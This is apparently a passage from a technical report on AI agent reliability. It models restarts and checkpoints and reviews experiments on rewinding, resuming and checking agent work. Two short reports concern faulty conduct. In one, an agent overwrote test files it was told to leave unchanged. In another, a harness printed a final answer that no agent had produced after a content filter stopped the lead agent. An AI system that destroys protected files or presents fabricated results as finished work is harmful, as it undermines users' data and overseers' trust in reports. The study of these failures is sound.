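Failures are also evidence of how hard a task is. If each task has a constant hazard but hazards differ between tasks, an agent that has failed n times at a task as long as its horizon has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding on the next attempt. After ten failures, the chance is one in 12, or about one in 70 if k is 2. If all tasks were equally hard, it would still be one in two, however often the agent had failed. A user deciding whether to pay for another attempt therefore needs to know how much tasks differ in difficulty, which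 the 50% horizon does not measure.

The mean completion time depends on the explanation too. Measure time in human hours of work and suppose that failures show at once. Averaging the mean under RESTART, (e^(λt) − 1)/λ, over the exponential distribution of λ gives

E[X] = h ln(h / (h − t))

for tasks shorter than the horizon, and infinity for all others. If the same horizon curve came from a hazard that falls within every attempt, an eight-hour task with a one-hour horizon would take 19.8 hours on average.

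The mean can be infinite only if some tasks are arbitrarily hard, and a collection of 228 tasks cannot show whether such tasks exist. A limit on difficulty, like a maximum job length, would make the mean finite, but it could still be large. The shares of unsolved tasks in the table are more reliable because they depend much less on the hardest tasks.

### Checkpoints when tasks differ

Now suppose that the agent saves its work every τ hours at no cost, and that each task still has its own constant hazard throughout. For a task of length L, averaging the mean with checkpoints over λ in the same way gives

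E[X] = (L/τ) · h · ln(h / (h − τ)).

With checkpoints, the mean completion time is finite for any spacing τ shorter than the horizon h, however long the task is. But a few tasks have a very high hazard and take extremely long even with checkpoints. In a task of hazard λ, a segment needs e^(λτ) attempts on average, and the chance that λ exceeds a value x falls like e^(−hx). The chance of needing more than n attempts therefore falls like n^(−h/τ), a power tail with index h/τ. The completion time has a tail with the same index, apart from a logarithmic factor, because attempts at hard tasks fail sooner.

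For an eight-hour task and a one-hour horizon:

| Spacing | Mean with the same hazard for all tasks (hours) | Mean with hazards that differ (hours) | Tail index with hazards that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11.5 | infinite | 1 |
| 45 minutes | 10.5 | 14.8 | 1.33 |
| 30 minutes | 9.6 | 11.1 | 2 |
| 15 minutes | 8.7 | 9.2 | 4 |
| 7.5 minutes | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8 |

With half-hourly checkpoints, the mean completion time when hazards differ between tasks is within an hour and a half of the mean when all tasks have the same hazard. But if hazards differ, about one task in 2,200 takes more than 100 hours, which practically never happens if they are the same. Fixed spacing therefore no longer removes the power tail when hazards differ, although frequent checkpoints make it thin. Spacing checkpoints well below the horizon is safer than spacing them close to it, even when saving takes some time.

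If k is 2, checkpoints cannot make the mean finite, because the statistical model includes so many extremely hard tasks that even a short segment takes infinitely long on average. This result is a poor basis for a decision, since it again depends on difficulties far beyond those in the data. It does suggest that checkpoints are little use when the agent lacks the ability to complete even a short segment. Switching to a different AI model or giving the agent a hint could reduce the difficulty itself.

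### What a resumed agent inherits

For a job on a machine, a checkpoint stores everything that affects the remaining work. An agent's checkpoint might hold only the files, or it might also hold the context, which is the record of instructions, actions and results that the model reads before each step. Keeping the context makes no difference if the hazard depends only on the task, as in the mixture of constant hazards, but it may matter a great deal if the hazard changes during a run.

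If the hazard really does fall as each task proceeds, a plausible cause is that the agent learns as it works, for example how the code fits together and how to run the tests. Much of this knowledge is in its context, so an agent that resumes with the right files but an empty context may face the high starting hazard again.

If an agent's success rate follows the same log-logistic curve on every task, with a slope of 1 and a one-hour horizon, one continuous run at an eight-hour task succeeds one time in nine. Eight separate one-hour sessions, each starting with an empty context, all succeed only one time in 256, so dividing the task without checks lowers the chance of success. Repeating the whole task until it passes a final check takes 72 hours on average. With a perfect check at the end of every hour and a return to the last checkpoint after each failure, fresh sessions take an average of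 16 hours. If the agent could restore its context along with its files, the average would fall to 10.7 hours. Most of the time saved comes from the checks and checkpoints, and a smaller part comes from keeping the context.

Context can also do harm. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a task that needed no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn it got another word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without error less than half the time.

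To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. The more errors the history held, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. The length of the history itself affected larger models less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But errors in the history made larger models less accurate too.

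If any error is fatal, this finding does not imply a rising hazard, because the hazard covers only attempts that have not failed yet, and self-conditioning starts only after the first error. Self-conditioning matters when an agent can correct its errors, because the record of them stays in the context, and when a retry keeps the context of a failed attempt.

For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours with a clean context and thirty minutes once the context holds an error. A one-hour segment then succeeds 71% of the time on the first attempt. If the agent retries with the old context, each retry succeeds only 25% of the time, and the segment takes 2.2 attempts on average. If it clears the context before each retry, the average is 1.4. These half-lives are invented, and clearing a real agent's context would also discard any useful knowledge it held.

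Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models, while asking those models to check their own answers did not remove it completely. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Since most current agents use reasoning models, the effect may be weaker for them than for the models of 2025. But the models were tested on adding up numbers, which is much simpler than repairing a program, and a false belief about how a program works could mislead a reasoning model too.

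Zhao proposes an experiment that could separate these effects. It would run an agent repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several lengths, so that differences between tasks don't affect the comparison. Planting errors in some runs would then show how much the hazard depends on mistakes in the agent's context and how well the agent recovers from them.

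## Experiments with agents that restart, continue or resume

Since late 2025, several research groups have measured what happens when AI agents start over, continue or return to a saved state after a failure. The formulas for restarts and checkpoints predict well how much work arithmetic tasks take, where a program can check every intermediate number. On engineering tasks, some of the formulas' assumptions don't hold, and an agent that simply continues often fails to recover from damage it has already done.

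### Arithmetic with a check every k steps

In their study of agent harnesses, Zhao and colleagues tested their cost formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each task was a chain of 16 calculations. At every step the model multiplied the current number by one constant, added another, and kept the last 16 digits. A program checked the result after every k steps and, if it was wrong, sent the model back to the last result that had passed. When k = 16, the program checks only the final result, so a wrong answer sends the model back to the start, which is the RESTART policy.

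Based on separate calibration chains, the model gets an estimated 4.9% of steps wrong. The forecasts were fixed before the test. If errors are independent and the error rate per step is ε, a segment of k steps should take (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average.

| Steps per segment | Attempts per segment, forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

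If a check costs as much as c model calls, a chain of n steps costs

(n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k)

calls on average. With a check every four steps and c = 1, the forecast was 24.4 calls and the measured cost was 24.2. The next table applies the formula to other prices and spacings.

| Steps per segment | Check costs 1 call | Check costs 4 calls | Check costs 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 | 84.1 | 286 |
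| 4 | 24.4 | 39.1 | 97.8 |
| 8 | 26.9 | 35.8 | 71.7 |
| 16 | 37.9 | 44.6 | 71.4 |

In the experiment, the spacing that used the fewest calls matched the forecast for all three check sizes. It was four steps for the smallest checks, eight for the middle size and the whole chain for the largest, which took sixteen calls each. Restarting from scratch was therefore the best policy with the largest checks. But its forecast advantage over a check every eight steps is tiny, and exists only because the chain is short. On a much longer chain with checks of the same size, the best spacing under the formula is about twelve steps.

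If the error rate stayed the same, a chain of 160 steps would take about 3,100 whole attempts under RESTART, or half a million calls. Checking every four steps, with one call per check, would reduce the total to about 244 calls. The figure of 3,100 is very uncertain because it is the forecast number of attempts for 16 steps raised to the tenth power. Using the measured 2.083 attempts instead gives about 1,500. In a separate set of 100 unchecked chains, GPT-6 Astra got 51 right, against a forecast of 45. Allowing for sampling error, that result alone is compatible with anything from about 150 to 7,000 attempts at 160 steps.

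Zhao and colleagues also tested whether they could use the theory to choose a good policy in advance. The candidates included working without checks, voting on each step, checking each step, and checking at intervals. The aim was to get at least 90% of chains right with the fewest calls, counting each check as 0.874 of a call. Using a rule fixed beforehand, they chose to check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy failed once and used the equivalent of 25.2 calls per chain, as forecast. This was the fewest of any policy that met the 90% target.

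Before each check in the test, ordinary code combined a segment's calculations into a single multiplication and addition, and this work was not counted. Most real tasks can't be simplified this way; four edits to a program, for example, can't be combined into one edit that is easy to verify.

The errors were also not independent with one common rate, since some steps produced wrong answers far more often than others when the model repeated them many times. The forecasts still held, partly because the assumption of independent errors at a common rate matters little when checks are frequent. If the model had failed 4.9% of steps at first and then half of its retries, single steps would have taken about 1.10 attempts on average instead of the measured 1.05. Most retries must therefore have succeeded.

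Zhao and colleagues prove a version of the formula that does not require errors to be independent. If the chance of an error at each step always stays between two limits, whatever has happened before, the average number of attempts lies between the formula's values for those limits. With limits of 3% and 7%, the two values differ by only 18% for four-step segments, but they are about 130 and 110,000 attempts for a 160-step task that restarts from scratch after each error.

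A short job can take the fewest input tokens when it is done all at once. On chains of sixteen mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra got the final answer right for 65 of 70 chains when it received a whole chain in one call, and for all 70 when it worked problem by problem with a check after each. The single call used 1,311 input tokens, less than half as many as the checked version. If a perfect final check had caught the five wrong answers, and retries were as accurate as first attempts, restarting would have taken an average of about 1,400 input tokens per chain.

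### A million moves without going back

Meyerson and colleagues took the opposite approach and checked every step. Their Towers of Hanoi system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model by 2025 standards. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned only the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted a move only once it led by three votes, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

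The system never returned to an earlier position, so an error from a wrong vote would have stayed. The run therefore depended on every vote being right. Voting took at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total.

Longer segments would have made the cost much higher. If each call produced m moves, votes would count only when whole sequences matched, and the cost would grow like p^(−m), where p is the chance of getting a single move right. With one error in a thousand moves, calls of 100 moves raise the cost by about 10%, calls of 1,000 multiply it by 2.7, and calls of 10,000 multiply it by about 22,000. RESTART shows the same exponential growth, although this system compares answers instead of repeating failed work.

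As in the arithmetic chains, a few steps were much harder than the rest. In two trial runs over 10,000 random moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted responses were a sign of likely errors. Discarding those responses removed some of the repeated errors.

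The experiment shows that an agent with a noticeable error rate can finish an extremely long job if the job divides into tiny steps with clear answers. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model did not have to plan. In program repair, it is harder to define a single step or to recognise that two repairs are equivalent when counting votes.

### Continuing, restarting and rewinding on engineering tasks

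*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared recovery strategies on 82 engineering tasks, such as repairing a software library or cleaning up after a security incident. Each task had five to twelve requirements, which the agent could not see as a list. When the agent submitted its work, a program tested the requirements in order and described the first one the work did not meet. A run ended when the agent met every requirement, or when five submissions in a row failed at the same requirement. Runs had no limit on time, steps or tokens.

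An agent that continued kept its files and context. An agent that restarted got the original files and an empty context, plus notes on how earlier attempts had failed. An agent that rewound chose an earlier step of its run. The harness restored the files and context to that point and added a note the agent had written about the abandoned work. The harness saved a checkpoint at every model call.

| | Continue | Restart with notes | Rewind |
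|---|---|---|---|
| 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| 82 tasks, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 70.8% | 83.1% |

On the 82 tasks, continuing was clearly worse than starting over. The agent's failures left behind wrong files and wrong beliefs that it then had to work with. In the theory of machine failures, continuing is never worse, because RESUME loses no work.

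In one example, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads FITS files (a format for astronomical images), build a catalogue of images, and leave six deliberately malformed test files unchanged. The continuing agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six test files. It could not recreate them exactly and met nine of the ten requirements.

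The restarting agent got the test files back each time but lost its repairs. It restarted 26 times and never met all the requirements in one attempt. In some attempts it damaged the test files again, and in others it left out a required changelog entry. The rewinding agent made the same mistake as the continuing one, returned to the point just before the catalogue, and kept its repairs. It then met all ten requirements.

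Rewinding had a larger advantage on longer runs. Zhuang and colleagues divided the tasks into thirds by how long the continuing agent had worked on them. Rewinding was only slightly ahead of the best alternative in the shortest third, and much further ahead in the other two. This fits the theory, in which checkpoints matter more as jobs get longer. But a run can also be long because the agent got stuck, and rewinding should help stuck runs most, which weakens the pattern as evidence about task length.

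On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public collection of 89 command-line tasks, restarting did worse than continuing. Restarted runs also met fewer of the criteria on average, 79% compared with 89% for continued runs. Restarting discards sound work as well as faulty work, so whether it helps depends on how much of each there is. Rewinding again did best, but it solved only four more tasks than continuing, a difference that could be due to chance.

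A fourth strategy was meant to prevent errors rather than recover from them. A separate model reviewed every action and blocked those it classified as unsafe. With GPT-5.4, the success rate was 34.1%, far below the rate when the agent continued without review.

These experiments measure how often agents succeed, not how long they take. Under the theory's assumptions, with a perfect check and no limit on attempts, an agent would eventually finish every task under any recovery strategy, and only the time taken would differ. In the experiment, the rule about five identical failures ended most unsuccessful runs. The success rates therefore indicate how often an agent got stuck under each strategy. They don't show whether rewinding saves hours or tokens on tasks that an agent can finish either way.

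### Measured time after one interruption

Two other studies did measure time. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* used Qwen3 30B, an open-weight model, on 30 tasks it could normally complete, such as managing files or booking trips. The experimenters interrupted each run once with a temporary fault, such as a tool error, either at the second call or about 70% of the way through. The agent then restarted from the beginning or resumed with a notice about the error. The table gives the average time per successful task, including time spent on unsuccessful runs.

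| Time of the fault | Restart | Resume |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 20.3 seconds | 25.9 seconds |
| Late | 27.7 seconds | 21.3 seconds |

If lost work had been the fault's only effect, resuming would have been faster in both cases. After a late fault, restarting would have taken about 1.7 times as long as resuming, but it took only 1.3 times as long. Resumed agents used more energy than the remaining work should have needed, and they succeeded less often. After early faults, 91 of 120 resumed runs ended correctly, compared with 112 of 120 restarted runs.

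Restarting needs less energy per success when

(S + E)/p_R < (E + Δ)/p_K.

Here S is the energy already spent when the fault occurs, E is the energy of a complete new run, and Δ is the extra energy a resumed run uses beyond the remaining work. The success rates are p_R for restarting and p_K for resuming. If the fault occurs early, S is small, so even a modest difference in success rates is enough to favour restarting. The same trade-off would apply to time or money.

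Under the best fixed policy, the agent went back to the start of the user's current request and the harness restored both the conversation and the tools. Averaged over all types of fault, this policy used 6.5% more energy than the best choice for each type, compared with 15.2% more for always resuming and 18.7% more for always restarting.

The experiment could not show exponential growth because each run had only one planned fault, and restarting after a single interruption at most doubles the work, however long the task is.

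In *RippleCP*, Akewar and Ranjan (2026) measured how much time a checkpoint saves a coding agent. They interrupted GPT-5.4 on 12 software repair tasks and compared recoveries with and without a particular checkpoint. The first checkpoint protected 157 seconds of work on average and saved 100 seconds, after subtracting the four seconds it took to create. A second checkpoint, one step later, protected another 42 seconds of work but saved no measurable time.

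Akewar and Ranjan describe recovery as "a re-derivation rather than a replay". The agent works out the lost result again instead of repeating its earlier actions, and its second route may be shorter. The standard formulas can overstate the time needed to redo lost work, because RESTART assumes that the job has the same length on every attempt. The runs had only three or four steps, with about three quarters of the work in the first, so they provide little evidence about later checkpoints in a long job.

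Shorter second attempts would slow the exponential growth without stopping it. If every retry took 64% of the original time, as the first checkpoint's figures suggest, and the hazard per hour stayed the same, a retry of a job eight half-lives long would succeed about once in 35 attempts instead of once in 256. A retry of a job twice as long would succeed about once in 1,200 attempts.

### Whether the check sees the failure

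In both sets of experiments where agents redid rejected work (the arithmetic chains and the engineering tasks), a program tested the actual result. Many agents work without such a program, and their mistakes can stay hidden for a long time. In 95 failed runs examined by Wang and colleagues, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. In the larger of their two collections, the median delay before the fault became visible was 67% of the run.

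The harness can also hide a failure. In 25 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A check for only a final answer would have accepted these runs as finished.

Undetected errors seem especially harmful to agents that resume. In a small part of the energy study, the experimenters replaced an early action with a wrong one that the tool accepted without reporting an error. Only 3 of 13 resumed runs then ended correctly, compared with 12 of 13 restarted ones. The two groups did not contain exactly the same tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

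### Whether the checkpoint is clean

The formula for checkpoints assumes that the last saved state is correct. This held for the arithmetic chains because the harness saved only results that had passed a check. A harness that saves at regular intervals and restores the latest copy would usually violate the assumption. If a fault enters 18% of the way through a run and is found after another 67% of the run, about four fifths of the checkpoints saved by then contain it.

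It is also easy to go back too far or not far enough. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues traced the fault to a step before the one human annotators had marked as the decisive mistake, usually because the false assumption was already in the plan. Resuming just before the marked step would have kept that assumption.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system in which a language model chooses the restore point. The model is instructed that a checkpoint with the same obstacle will reproduce the same failure, and that it should prefer the latest checkpoint without the obstacle, which keeps the most sound work. It also receives a count of how often the agent has already returned to each checkpoint without success. The system applies the reasoning from the earlier example of a damaged checkpoint.

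### Whether the environment comes back too

Zhuang and colleagues tested how much the files, the context and the notes each matter by removing one part of their method at a time.

| Version of rewinding, GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 87.8% |
| Context stays as it was, files go back | 65.9% |
| No notes from the abandoned attempt | 51.2% |
| Files stay as they were, context goes back | 43.9% |

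Restoring only the context gave the worst result, well below the 62.2% for agents that simply continued, so restoring part of an agent's checkpoint can be worse than restoring none of it. The restored context describes the files as they were at the checkpoint, but the files still contain later changes that the agent has no record of.

Even the complete method restores only part of the environment. It reverts files in the agent's working directory, but it cannot undo network requests or changes in outside services. It also does not revert the contents of git directories, which store a project's history.

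That exception could matter for one of the 82 tasks, in which the agent has to purge leaked passwords from a project's history and recover colleagues' work that survives only as loose fragments of that history. If the agent purges first, it destroys that work. Rewinding would presumably not bring it back, but restarting from the original copy of the project would.

### Whether retries are independent

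Zhuang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at a temperature of zero, at which a model almost always picks its most probable next word. An agent that returns to a checkpoint with an unchanged context is therefore likely to make the same choice again. This probably explains much of the drop from 87.8% to 51.2% when the agent got no notes. The notes changed the context, so the agent could make a different choice on its next attempt.

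An agent with notes from earlier attempts can improve its chances on each new attempt, which breaks the renewal assumption. Suppose a job is four half-lives long, so the first attempt has a 1 in 16 chance of success. If every attempt has the same chance, the job takes 16 attempts on average, and 36% of such jobs need more than 16. If the agent learns enough from each failure to lower its hazard by a tenth, the average drops to 6.3 attempts, and only about 0.2% of jobs need more than 16. The figure of a tenth is invented, but the example shows that a little learning can make long runs of failures much rarer.

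Failures are also a sign that the task is hard. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which a continuing agent had got stuck and made two identical copies of each. Both copies received a message telling them that the work had failed repeatedly and to try a different approach, but only one could rewind. The copies that could rewind recovered in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for those that could only continue.

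Both rates are far below the 62.2% and 87.8% that the same strategies achieved from the beginning of a task. Notes and a choice of checkpoints improved the agent's chances considerably, but the chances remained lower than on a first attempt, whereas the renewal assumption requires them to be equal.
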